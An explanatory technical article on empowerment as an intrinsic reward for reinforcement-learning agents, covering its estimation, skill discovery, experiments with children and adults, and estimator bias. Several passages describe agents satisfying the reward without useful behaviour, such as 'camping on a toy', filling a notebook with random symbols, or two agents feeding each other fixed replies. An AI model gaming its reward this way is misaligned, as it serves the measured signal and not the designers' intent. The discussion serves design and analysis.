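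Noisy actions take longer. Consider again the system in which one action tosses a fair coin to reset a binary state and the other holds the state fixed. The rounds go like this, in bits:

| Round | Probability of tossing | d for holding | d for tossing | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
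| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Holding always gives the same result and is easier to recognise, so the algorithm makes it more frequent, which also makes it less distinctive. The algorithm converges when both actions have the same d, which is the capacity. An agent rewarded for outcome entropy would instead toss the coin every time.

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, cite the guarantee that the algorithm converges from any starting point that gives every action a nonzero probability, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. An action that starts with zero probability would stay at zero, because each update multiplies the action's current probability.

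The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of action sequences. Each n-step sequence counts as one action, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each further step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of single actions. The whole calculation must also be repeated from scratch for every state. In Jung and colleagues' version, which estimates d from random samples because states are continuous, the computation per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With six actions, going from three steps to five raises the number of sequences from 216 to 7,776, so each round takes about 1,300 times as much computation.

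When the actions themselves are continuous, there is no list to work through. Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the actions are small and their effects approximately linear, and arrive at a capacity of

C(s) = max ½ ∑ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with ∑ σᵢ = P

Here ρᵢ measures how strongly actions can move the state in the i-th direction, σᵢ is the effort the agent puts into that direction, and P is the total effort available. Without the limit P, as Belikov explains, an agent could increase its information forever by making larger and larger movements. If there were no noise, even a limited range of movements would carry infinite information, since every tiny difference would count as a distinct outcome. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little artificial noise to deterministic simulations to represent the limited precision of a real robot.

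*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) maximises only the spread of the final state, which corresponds to the outcome entropy. It can leave out the entropy that remains once the actions are known, because that entropy comes entirely from artificial noise of the same strength everywhere. Omitting it shifts every state's reward equally and doesn't change their order. In a system where noise is stronger in some places than in others, the same shortcut would again reward the agent for seeking out the noisier places.

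### How far ahead to look

A one-step reward can miss control that takes more than one step. In Belikov's minimal example, an agent presses a button twice, choosing 0 or 1 each time. It sees 0 at the start and after the first press, whatever it chose. After the second press, it sees the exclusive-or of its two choices, which is 0 if they were the same and 1 if they differed.

Suppose the agent presses at random. The first press changes nothing visible, so I(A₀;S₁|S₀) = 0. The second press also seems to have no effect. After a 0 the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true after a 1, so I(A₁;S₂|S₁) = 0. Adding up the one-step rewards gives zero. But the pair of presses determines the result completely:

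I(A₀,A₁;S₂|S₀) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The missing bit appears when the calculation treats the two presses as one action. It would also appear if the calculation were conditioned on the first press, because the second press then decides the result. The example depends on the world storing the first press where the agent cannot see it, and on the agent pressing at random. If the agent always pressed 0 first, its second press would control the result, and it would earn the bit in one-step rewards.

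The general measure is k-step empowerment:

E_k(s₀) = max over p(a₀,…,a_{k−1}) of I(A₀,…,A_{k−1};S_k|s₀)

Leibfried and colleagues argue that one-step empowerment can be enough if an agent sums it over its whole future, because states with many reachable successors then still get high values. Their agents see the full state of the world. A sum of one-step rewards goes wrong for agents that don't, such as Belikov's.

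The horizon also determines how far away an opportunity can be and still count. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, where each move goes in a random direction 20 percent of the time. It ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes, with low values in the corners and high values in the centre. A waiting passenger raised the value only of its own square and of squares up to two steps away, from which the taxi could still reach and pick up the passenger within three steps. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses a five-step horizon so that an agent in an arena with several rooms can take the other rooms into account while the calculation stays manageable.

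Effects can also arrive late or last a while. Tiomkin and colleagues generalise the definition so that the agent acts during one period, waits through another, and compares its actions with everything that happens in a third. A designer could use the waiting period for a heater that takes ten minutes to warm a room. Looking further ahead does not always increase the measured control. In the three-state world, the capacity of state 1 peaked at two steps and then declined.

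Fixed sequences also prevent the agent from correcting its mistakes. Suppose it may turn the 90 percent dial twice, or turn it once and then leave it alone. If it chooses both moves in advance, only the last turn counts and the dial still carries 1.37 bits. If it looks at the dial after the first turn and tries again only after a slip, it misses its target 1 time in 100 and the choice of target carries about 1.90 bits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that includes such corrections. The definition replaces the sequence of actions with a choice among skills, which are policies that react to each new state, and measures the outcome at a random later time instead of after a fixed number of steps.

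### A state's empowerment and a policy's reward

A designer can reward an agent for being in states with high empowerment, or give it the reward r at each step so that it learns to act in ways that show in the outcome. The two rewards lead to different behaviour.

Ji and colleagues call the first quantity potential empowerment and the second effective empowerment, and they illustrate the difference with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top, from which it could go anywhere, and stays there. If it is rewarded for effective empowerment instead, it learns to run down the hill by many different routes.

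Suppose four paths lead down from the top and the agent can also stay where it is. It then has five distinct outcomes and a potential empowerment of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. An agent that always stays receives 2.32 bits at every step under the first reward. Under the second it receives nothing, because an action that never varies conveys no information, so the agent must vary its choices to earn that reward.

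Effective empowerment also depends on whose actions one measures. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes estimates that use the actions in a recorded dataset. If the recorded agent never touched a switch, its estimated control over the switch is zero, although the channel capacity from its actions to the switch might be 1 bit.

Potential empowerment is harder to compute because the agent must solve a maximisation before it can evaluate a state. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the agent generates action sequences for this maximisation only as internal planning, separately from the actions it carries out.

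Chung and colleagues argue that this separation makes it hard to see how the objective relates to the resulting behaviour. They use one set of action probabilities for both purposes, measuring the spread of outcomes around the movements the robot plans to make. Their controller brought a simulated one-legged hopping robot that had fallen over into a stable crouch, with no instruction to get up. A standard empowerment controller failed to steady the robot.

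*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies together. The first learns skills whose effects are easy to tell apart, and its success from a given state provides an estimate, normally too low, of that state's empowerment. The second receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where the estimate is high. In each episode, the agent follows the second policy first, then tries a skill from the state it reaches. In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, the agents learned early in training to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear.

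For that experiment the researchers calculated empowerment only over the agent's inventory, leaving out its health, hunger and thirst. An agent empowered over its health would need to be able to set it to many different levels, and one way to do that is to learn a skill that lowers it.

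## Requiring different actions to lead to distinct outcomes

Mutual information measures both how well an action predicts its outcome and how well the outcome reveals the action. To earn it as a reward, an agent must therefore meet the distinctness criterion, which requires that an observer who sees only the outcome can tell which action the agent took. Computing the reward by inferring the action from the outcome is often easier, and it makes some of the reward's weaknesses easier to see.

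### The inverse form

The inverse form of mutual information consists of two uncertainties about the action:

I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S',s)

H(A|s) is the uncertainty about the action before seeing the outcome, and is high if the agent varies its actions. H(A|S',s) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the outcome, and is low if different actions lead to different outcomes.

To see that this equals the forward form, consider the total uncertainty about the action and the outcome together. One can learn the action first and then the outcome, or the other way round, and the total is the same:

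H(A|s) + H(S'|A,s) = H(S'|s) + H(A|S',s)

Rearranging gives H(A|s) − H(A|S',s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|A,s). The equality also holds for each individual step, because p(a|s',s)/p(a|s) = p(s'|a,s)/p(s'|s) by Bayes' rule.

In the four rooms, where the agent presses both buttons equally often, the two forms reach the same result from different numbers:

| Room | Forward form | Inverse form | Mutual information |
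|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 − 0 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| TV | 4 − 4 | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Lamp and TV | 5 − 4 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Remote | 3 − 2 | 1 − 0 | 1 |

In the remote room, outcomes can be distinct without being predictable. No one can predict which of the 16 pictures will follow the picture button, but any of them shows that the agent pressed it. Information about the action is lost only when two actions can lead to the same outcome. This happens with the dial that shows the setting the agent chose only 90 percent of the time, because whatever setting it shows, there is a 10 percent chance that the agent chose another.

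### Learning to guess the action

Suppose the lamp stands beside a screen of 10,000 random black-and-white pixels. The forward form subtracts 10,000 bits from 10,001, so an error of one part in 10,000 in either number can cancel the lamp's single bit. The inverse form still subtracts 0 from 1, and a model that predicts the button can ignore the screen.

The agent already knows π(a|s), the probabilities with which it chooses its own actions. It only has to learn an inverse model q(a|s',s), and it can then use the reward

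r = log₂ q(a|s',s) − log₂ π(a|s)

Belikov considers this model much easier to learn than a model of all possible next states. In his grid world, an agent in the central cell can move to any of four neighbours, but once it has moved, only one action could have caused that move.

An imperfect inverse model also tends to make the reward too low rather than too high. In the lamp room, an untrained model gives each button a probability of 1/2, and the reward is 0. A model that gives the correct button a probability of 0.9 yields log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits, and a perfect model yields the full bit. Belikov shows that the average reward never exceeds the true mutual information, provided the average covers fresh experience from the agent's current behaviour. The forward form has no such guarantee, because it subtracts the log-probability given by the model that leaves the action out, and errors in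 that model raise the average reward.

The inverse model can be harder to learn than the forward model. If a robot with 40 joints warms a room and the only sensor is a thermometer, predicting the temperature is simpler than working out 40 joint movements from it. Long action sequences cause a similar difficulty, because the inverse model may have to choose among thousands of them.

### Guessing skills instead of actions

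Sequences raise a second problem for agents that react to what they see. Computing the reward requires the probability of the sequence the agent chose. An agent that fixes its whole sequence in advance knows this probability. If it instead picks each action after seeing the latest state, the probability depends on all the ways the environment could have responded, and Belikov calls computing it intractable in all but the simplest cases.

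Skill discovery gets round this by having the agent choose a label before it acts. A typical method goes like this:

1. Draw a skill z at random from a fixed list, with probability p(z).
2. Act for a while with a policy that takes both z and the current state as inputs.
3. Give the resulting state to a classifier, which estimates the probability q(z|s') of each skill.
4. Reward the agent with log₂ q(z|s') − log₂ p(z).
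5. Train the classifier on the correct label, and start again.

With eight equally likely skills, an untrained classifier assigns each a probability of 1/8, and the reward is 0. Suppose skill 5 drifts north slightly more often than the others. The classifier learns to associate north with skill 5, so the policy gets more reward by going north when given skill 5 and elsewhere when given the others. The reward is 2 bits when the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits when it is certain. Static on a screen carries no information about the skill label, so it adds no reward.

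Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra introduced a method of this kind in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). As Ji and colleagues describe it in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, it maximises the information between the skill and the state at the end of the episode, given the state at the start. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues followed with *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), in which the classifier sees single states from anywhere along the path. Their objective has three parts:

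I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The objective rewards high mutual information between states and skills, so that each skill leads to recognisable states. It also rewards varied actions in each state, measured by H(A|S). From this it subtracts the information that actions give about the skill beyond what the state gives, so an agent gains nothing from a skill that is recognisable only by its movements. The difference measures how much the agent's actions vary in a given state within a single skill.

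Belikov describes several ways an agent can satisfy this objective without learning much. In one, the agent starts at the centre of a disc and observes its position. It can assign each skill a wedge of the disc and take a tiny step into the correct one. With eight skills, it earns the full 3 bits while staying near the centre, and adding more skills only makes the wedges thinner. A robot whose classifier sees several states at a time can earn the reward by waving its arms in different patterns.

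The objective can also discourage useful skills. A robot might put a spoon in a mug by placing it there or by scooping it up with the mug. Both methods end in the same state, which makes them harder to tell apart, so the agent tends to avoid learning both. Belikov suggests splitting the label into two parts and having the classifier predict the first from the early states and the second from the final state. Skills that differ only in the first part of the label can then reach the same result by different routes. He also suggests adding a reward for novelty, which would draw the agent away from the centre of the disc.

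### Skills as a measure of a state

Skill discovery rewards a policy for what it does, usually from one starting state. Two papers from 2026 judge how good a starting state is by how distinct the skills are.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that the empowerment of a state is a kind of radius. Every policy the agent could follow from state s gives some probability distribution p over future states. Their theorem says that

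E(s) = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q)

where D(p‖q) = ∑ p log₂(p/q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution p is from q. The formula finds the central distribution q whose distance to the farthest reachable p is as small as possible, and that distance is the empowerment.

In a one-step version of the lamp room, the agent can make "on" certain or "off" certain. The centre is an even chance of each, and both extremes are log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit from it, so the radius is 1 bit. In a one-step version of the TV room, every policy gives the same distribution over 16 pictures. The centre is that same distribution, so the noise adds nothing to the radius, which is 0 for any number of pictures.

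When the agent chooses its skills optimally, every skill is the same distance from the centre. Similarly, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm stops when every action it still uses is equally far from the average outcome.

For worlds with a finite number of states, Ji and colleagues also express empowerment as time saved. Suppose four skills each lead reliably to a different room. An agent that picks a skill at random on every attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a particular room, while an agent that uses the right skill needs one. The saving is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits, which is the state's empowerment. Accordingly, their agent in a small grid world fetched a key that opened other areas, then went to the middle of the room, from which it could reach the most places.

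High empowerment also gives some guarantee of usefulness. Suppose someone assigns a random reward to every state after the agent has learned its skills, and the agent picks the best skill for those rewards. Ji and colleagues prove that the average reward of the best skill is at least about half the mutual information, measured in nats. The guarantee holds for a finite number of states and for random rewards that favour no state in advance.

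The average reward is a lower bound on empowerment, so it can't rank states by their empowerment. In one example, an agent can reliably reach either of two places from one starting state. From another, it can reach any of three places, but rather unreliably. The first state has more empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues test the idea in larger simulations. After a billion training steps in Crafter, their agents unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 in the best result the researchers knew of for an agent driven only by intrinsic exploration. Part of the gain may come from computing empowerment only over the inventory, since many achievements consist of gathering materials and making tools.

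In another simulation, a robot gripper learned to wait close to three blocks, then used its skills to knock them in different directions. Grippers trained with two earlier methods for maximising empowerment disturbed the blocks but did not stay near them.

### The star machines

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, by the psychologist Eunice Yiu and colleagues, reviews evidence that babies prefer distinct outcomes to merely varied ones. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to move it. In similar experiments, babies smiled and cooed when an effect consistently followed their actions, but not when it occurred independently of them. A 2023 study found that babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which moves the mobile less but makes it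 clearer what kicking does.

Yiu and her colleagues then tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults on three imaginary machines. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot, and a star dropped into a slot came out in a new size. Participants watched three stars go through each slot of each machine. If all slots are used equally often and the random machine produces all sizes equally often, the machines have these values in bits:

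| Machine | What comes out | Outcome entropy | Remaining entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same size from every slot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched | A size that matches the slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Random | Any size from any slot | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

Of the three rewards, only mutual information distinguishes the matched machine from both of the others. A reward for outcome entropy is the same for the matched and random machines, and a reward for predictability is the same for the matched and fixed machines.

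The participants first had to use the machines for new purposes. Each machine gained an extra-small slot, and the participants had to make an extra-small star. 46 percent of children and 81 percent of adults correctly chose the new slot on the matched machine, compared with a chance level of 33 percent. They then made hats of given sizes, and 56 percent of the children's choices and 87 percent of the adults' were correct. Both groups also did better than chance at making light bulbs of a given brightness, although they had only seen the machines change sizes.

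The researchers then asked participants which machine they would keep for making new things. Among children, 49 percent chose the matched machine and 20 percent chose the random one. Among adults, 75 percent chose the matched machine and probably 6.7 percent chose the random one. The paper's text gives the last figure as 66.7 percent, which is impossible if 75 percent chose the matched machine, and the test statistics beside it correspond to 90 adults choosing the matched machine, 22 the fixed one and 8 the random one.

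When asked which machine they would keep to play with, 59 percent of adults still chose the matched machine, but only 31 percent of children did. The children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

Anyone who has to make a small hat needs a machine that makes small hats on demand, whether or not they enjoy control for its own sake. The play question comes closest to testing intrinsic reward because it sets no task. On that question, the adults showed a clear preference for control, but the children did not.

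In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine combined control with noise, as in the lamp-and-TV room. On one machine the slot determined a star's brightness and its size was random, while on the other the slot determined size and brightness was random. Three sizes and three brightnesses make nine combinations, so each machine had an outcome entropy of 3.17 bits, of which the participant controlled 1.58 bits and the other 1.58 bits were noise.

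When asked to make an extra-large star, 46 percent of children and 63 percent of adults picked the correct slot out of eight. For an extra-bright star, 42 percent of children and 70 percent of adults picked correctly. When asked which machine to keep for making bigger things, 73 percent of children and 80 percent of adults chose the one that controlled size. For making brighter things, 71 percent of children and 88 percent of adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

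Both machines carry the same total information, so empowerment over the whole star would be the same for both. The participants chose correctly because the question specified which feature mattered.

### What counts as distinct

Whether two outcomes count as distinct depends on the sensor or model that reads them. Suppose an agent controls a dimmer with 64 positions. If its camera can distinguish all 64 brightness levels, the dimmer gives the agent log₂ 64 = 6 bits of empowerment. If the camera can distinguish only 8, the dimmer gives it 3 bits. A better camera therefore increases the agent's empowerment even though the agent has no more effect on the room.

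Designers can choose which differences count by choosing the classifier's inputs. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues placed a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When they computed empowerment over all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles, it learned to walk to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When they counted only the ball's position, it learned to walk to the ball and kick it in different directions. The robot could sense everything in both versions, and only the classifier's inputs differed.

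A very sensitive classifier can also cause problems. With all 42 variables, one version learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, so measured information was high even though the robot did nothing of interest. Ji and colleagues got better behaviour by letting the classifier recognise a skill only from how far and in what direction a learned description of the state had moved. Replacing this with a more flexible classifier made training less stable and the behaviour worse. Because high measured information did not guarantee interesting behaviour, they also checked their agents with separate measures, such as the robot's distance from the ball.

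In a continuous world without noise, the difficulty becomes extreme. Suppose an agent can slide a block to any point along a one-metre rail. A sensor that reads to the nearest centimetre can distinguish about 100 positions, which gives a capacity of about 6.6 bits. Reading to the nearest millimetre gives about 10 bits, and to the nearest micrometre about 20. With no limit on precision, the capacity is infinite, even on a rail one millimetre long, so empowerment can't be used to tell which rail gives the agent more control.

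Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this can make the measure useless for later tasks. For any number of skills and any distance, however small, they construct a continuous world in which the skills are all distinct but their outcomes lie within that distance of each other. Empowerment can then grow without limit, while any reward that varies smoothly from place to place is almost the same for every skill.

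Adding artificial noise keeps the capacity finite. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, use the same idea to derive a measure that needs no noise at all. Let the next state be g(s,A), where g is the deterministic law of motion, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε. The remaining entropy once one knows the action is then the entropy of the noise, so for very small ε the capacity is approximately

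C(s) ≈ max over p(a) of h(g(s,A)) − ln(ε√(2πe))

Here h is the entropy of a continuous variable, in nats. As ε shrinks, the last term makes the capacity grow towards infinity, but it adds the same amount in every state, so we can drop it, as Chung and colleagues do in their controller.

The remaining term is largest when the agent's choices spread the outcome evenly over the reachable volume, and its maximum is the logarithm of that volume. On the rails, this volume is the length of the rail, so the longer rail is better by log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits, a finite and sensible difference. The value for a single state depends on the unit of length, so only differences between states are meaningful.

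Daubt and Redder used the measure to make a simulated drone fly more safely. At each step, the program tried 150 one-second flight paths and estimated the volume that the drone could reach without a collision. It then multiplied the reward for approaching the target by the logarithm of c times that volume, where c is a constant. With a smaller c, the drone needs more free space before the reward becomes positive.

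On 100 test courses with gaps of varying width, the ordinary agent succeeded 82 percent of the time. The success rate was 89 percent with c = 10, 92 percent with c = 1, and 99 percent with c = 0.5. Flying past the obstacle took 7.6 seconds with c = 0.5, compared with 6.6 seconds for the ordinary agent. The researchers did not compare the method with other safety methods and ran no significance tests, so the result is preliminary.

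Daubt and Redder suggest their program extends naturally to random environments because it needs only a simulator. But dropping the remaining entropy is safe only when the noise is equally strong everywhere. If the simulator included gusts of wind in one corridor, the wind would increase the volume there, as if the agent had more room to manoeuvre.

### Distinctions that don't matter

Mutual information measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. An agent earns 6 bits per step for controlling a dimmer with 64 settings, if it can see them all, but only 1 bit for controlling a switch that opens or closes a hospital's oxygen supply.

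An agent rewarded for control may therefore stay with whatever object has the most settings. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games, which also offer many states and immediate, predictable control. The noisy TV poses a similar problem for agents rewarded for surprise, which stay with the object they can control least.

An agent can also produce noise through something it controls. Belikov imagines an agent that can change the pixels of an image. To get the most information, it should make every reachable image equally likely, and nearly all of those images look like noise. This noise passes the distinctness criterion because the agent chose every pixel, although a viewer could not tell it from static on a badly tuned TV.

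*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses *penalising* empowerment, in the hope that an agent with little influence will do little accidental damage, and gives two examples of the same weakness. In the first, the agent can press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. Pressing or not pressing is a choice between two actions, so it counts as at most 1 bit of empowerment, despite the enormous effect. In the second, someone nearby writes down everything the agent does. Empowerment is then as high as it can be, because the notes reveal every action, even if nobody reads the notes.

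Over ten steps with two actions each, the notes are worth 10 bits, while the final state of the electricity supply is still worth 1 bit. A penalty on empowerment would therefore push the agent away from the person with the notebook much more strongly than from the button, and a reward for empowerment would attract it to the notebook. The person isn't necessary, because, as Belikov points out, a robot with its own notebook can earn the maximum by filling it with random symbols.

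Ji and colleagues state the point as a theorem in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. If the rewards people care about depend on only some features of the world, a state can have arbitrarily high mutual information and still give an agent almost no ability to earn those rewards, because the measure doesn't identify which features matter.

Belikov thinks the toy problem probably can't be solved by changing the agent, so he proposes changing its environment. Real animals can't play all day because they run out of energy. He would give the agent an energy level that falls with every action. When it gets low, the agent's movements become noisy or some of its actions stop working. Suppose a rested agent can turn the four-setting dial correctly 90 percent of the time and a tired one only 50 percent. The dial's value then drops from 1.37 bits to 0.21 as the agent tires, so an agent that plans ahead has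 a reason to leave the dial and look for food, even though food brings no reward directly.

Belikov has proposed this experiment but reports no results yet. He thinks the approach is easy to apply to simulations of predators and prey but harder to apply elsewhere. It also leaves the dial as attractive as before to an agent that has just eaten. The agent would forage, return to the dial and play until it was tired again. This would interrupt the camping without giving the agent anything better to do.

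Other agents might help by competing for the toy or making its behaviour less predictable, but Belikov notes that this fails if the others behave very regularly, or if the agents divide the territory so that each has its own toy. Agents can also become toys for one another. If one agent sends a random message and the other has a fixed reply to each message, the sender fully controls what it hears next. With 64 possible messages and a different reply to each, the sender earns 6 bits per exchange. If the two agents take turns sending, both can keep earning this reward without saying anything useful.

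## Errors that let noise back into the reward, and how to test for them

Exact mutual information gives no reward for independent noise, but in practice an agent has to estimate mutual information from experience. Noise can get back into the reward if the agent has too few samples, compares each outcome with the wrong alternatives, or chooses actions by copying something that also determines the outcome.

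### Too few samples

The simplest way to estimate mutual information, called the plug-in estimate, is to count how often each action and outcome occur together and put the observed frequencies into the formula. In the TV room, where the true value is 0, this estimate is almost always positive. By chance, the agent will have seen some pictures slightly more often after one button than after the other, and the formula counts every such difference as control. Negative errors can't cancel these out, because mutual information computed from a table of counts is never below 0.

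Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the average excess:

excess ≈ (|A| − 1)(|S'| − 1) / (2N) nats

Here |A| is the number of actions, |S'| the number of possible outcomes and N the number of samples. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts the result from nats to bits. With two buttons and 1,000 samples, the excess reward is 15/2,000 = 0.0075 nats (about 0.01 bits) for 16 random pictures and 255/2,000 = 0.1275 nats (about 0.18 bits) for 256. The second figure is nearly a fifth of the reward for a working lamp.

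The excess arises because a limited sample misses some of the variety, which makes plug-in estimates of entropy too low. For the 256 pictures, both entropies are actually 8 bits. The estimate of outcome entropy uses all 1,000 samples and averages about 7.82 bits. The estimate of remaining entropy uses only about 500 samples for each button, so it misses more of the variety and averages about 7.63 bits. The difference is the 0.18 bits of unearned reward.

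This error is larger for a learning agent than in these numbers, because the excess reward is largest in the places the agent has visited least. After only 20 samples, the reward for the 16 random pictures is a little over half a bit. With 256 pictures, nearly every picture seen has appeared only once, so each seems to identify the button pressed before it, and the reward for the noise is about 0.93 bits. The reward for a perfect lamp is about 0.96 bits after the same number of samples. The reward for the noise shrinks as the agent collects more data, so an agent trained on it has a reason to keep moving to unfamiliar screens.

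Collecting more samples therefore reveals the error. Doubling the number of samples roughly halves the excess, once there are enough for the formula to hold, but barely changes the reward for real control.

Looking further ahead makes the problem much worse, because every sequence of actions counts as a separate action. To keep the excess from 16 random pictures below 0.01 bits, an agent with six actions would need about 233,000 samples from the same starting state for three-step sequences, and about 8.4 million for five-step sequences.

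One remedy is to subtract the expected excess from the estimate, as *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) does when it ranks pairs of variables. Bâ illustrates the excess with an imaginary motor insurance portfolio that has three age groups and four classes of claim. The mutual information between age and claims is only 0.0097 nats, but estimates from 100 samples exceed it by 0.03 nats on average, about three times the true value. In simulations, the corrected estimates were centred close to the true value.

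The correction fails when the table is large relative to the number of samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied four standard corrections to the same tables of counts. Where samples were plentiful, subtracting the excess given by the formula changed the estimate by 0.114 bits on average, less than the variation between repeated runs. Where samples were scarce, it changed the estimate by 3.739 bits on average and pushed one value down to −3.169 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The other three corrections also failed there, but they produced no impossible values that would reveal the failure.

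### Shuffling the actions

A designer can measure the excess without relying on the formula. The designer takes all the samples from one starting state, randomly shuffles the recorded actions among the outcomes, and recalculates the reward. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every action and outcome but removes any dependence between them, so the true mutual information is 0. A sound estimator gives 0 on average, and whatever a plug-in estimator gives is its excess.

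A single shuffle will not give exactly 0, so the designer needs to know how large a value chance can produce. Bâ uses a result by Samuel Wilks. If the action and outcome are independent, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (|A| − 1)(|S'| − 1) degrees of freedom. Two buttons and 16 pictures give 15 degrees of freedom, for which chance produces a value above 25 only 5 percent of the time. With N = 1,000 samples, the threshold is 25/2,000 = 0.0125 nats, or about 0.018 bits. An unshuffled reward of 0.015 bits could easily be due to chance, while 0.05 bits would be good evidence of a real connection.

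The approximation works even with modest samples. Bâ simulated 2,000 datasets from two independent binary variables, for which the statistic should average 1. It averaged 1.05 with 50 samples per dataset and 1.00 with 500.

If the reward comes from a neural network, the designer has to train a new network on the shuffled data. Suppose an inverse model has learned how the lamp works and gives the correct button a probability of 0.99. After shuffling, the recorded button matches the lamp only half the time, and the old model's average reward is

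½ × log₂(0.99/0.5) + ½ × log₂(0.01/0.5) ≈ −2.33 bits

This number shows only that the old model no longer fits the data. A new model would learn that the lamp gives no information about the shuffled buttons, and the reward computed from it would be close to 0.

### Scoring a model on data it has not seen

The inverse model's reward, log₂ q(a|s',s) − log₂ π(a|s), replaces counting with a learned model. It is a *variational lower bound*, and its average falls short of the true mutual information by exactly

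average of D( p(a|s',s) ‖ q(a|s',s) )

where p is the true probability of each action given what happened and q is the model's guess. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the guess is exactly right, so the average reward can't exceed the true value.

The guarantee depends on scoring the model on samples it has not trained on. Suppose a flexible model trains on 20 steps in the TV room, each with a different picture. It can learn which button went with which picture and give that button a probability of 0.9. Scored on the same 20 steps, it earns log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits per step, which is the plug-in error in another form. On new steps its confident guesses are right only half the time, so it averages

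½ × log₂(0.9/0.5) + ½ × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.74 bits

A model that always assigns each button a probability of 1/2 would earn 0, and no model can average more than that in the TV room. An agent can meet the condition by calculating the reward on each new batch of experience before training the model on it. A batch can still give a positive reward by luck, but negative rewards from other batches will cancel it in the long run.

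The drawback is that the agent gets too little reward for real control until its model has learned to recognise it. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes variational bounds on empowerment as often biased, unstable during training and in need of many samples. A complete system has to learn the inverse model, the action probabilities that maximise the information, and the policy that the agent follows, all at the same time. In the paper's experiments, earlier methods of this kind ranked states correctly in simple physical systems but not in more complicated ones.

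A general limit underlies these difficulties. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a result that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information needs exponentially many samples if it assumes nothing about the distributions. An estimator conservative enough never to overestimate control will therefore often miss large amounts of it, unless the designer makes assumptions about the world.

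Both papers by Zhao and colleagues make such an assumption. Their systems learn a description of the world in which the outcome is a linear function of the actions, plus Gaussian noise:

outcome = G(s) × actions + noise

Capacity is then quick to calculate from the matrix G(s). A picture that changes independently of the agent does not affect the true G(s), so it adds no control. But the 2019 version also assumes the noise is equally strong everywhere in the learned description, so it can overestimate the agent's control in noisier places.

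### Comparing an outcome with the wrong alternatives

A *contrastive estimator* gives a neural network a state, an action and several possible outcomes, and trains it to pick the outcome that really followed. It doesn't need to model probabilities explicitly. The more reliably the network picks the right outcome, the more information the state and action must carry about it. In the common version called InfoNCE, the estimate of this information is log₂ N − L, where N is the number of candidates and L is the network's average loss in bits.

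The choice of wrong candidates, called negatives, determines what the estimator measures. The usual practice is to take them from the same batch of training data, which contains outcomes from many different starting states. Belikov shows that the estimator then approximates the information that the state and action *together* carry about the outcome:

I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'|S)

The second term is the control we want to measure. The first term is high whenever the next state resembles the current one or can be predicted from it, and it has nothing to do with the action.

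Suppose the TV picks one of its 16 pictures at random when an episode begins and shows it until the episode ends. Anyone who knows the present picture can predict the next one, so I(S;S') = 4 − 0 = 4 bits. The agent earns 4 bits per step from a random picture it can't change. Other contents of the room give the following rewards, in bits, if the agent presses its two buttons equally often:

| Contents of the room | Information from the state | Information added by the action | Whole-batch reward |
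|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TV with a new picture every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TV with a frozen picture | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clock with 12 equally likely positions | 3.58 | 0 | 3.58 |
| Lamp and frozen picture | 4 | 1 | 5 |

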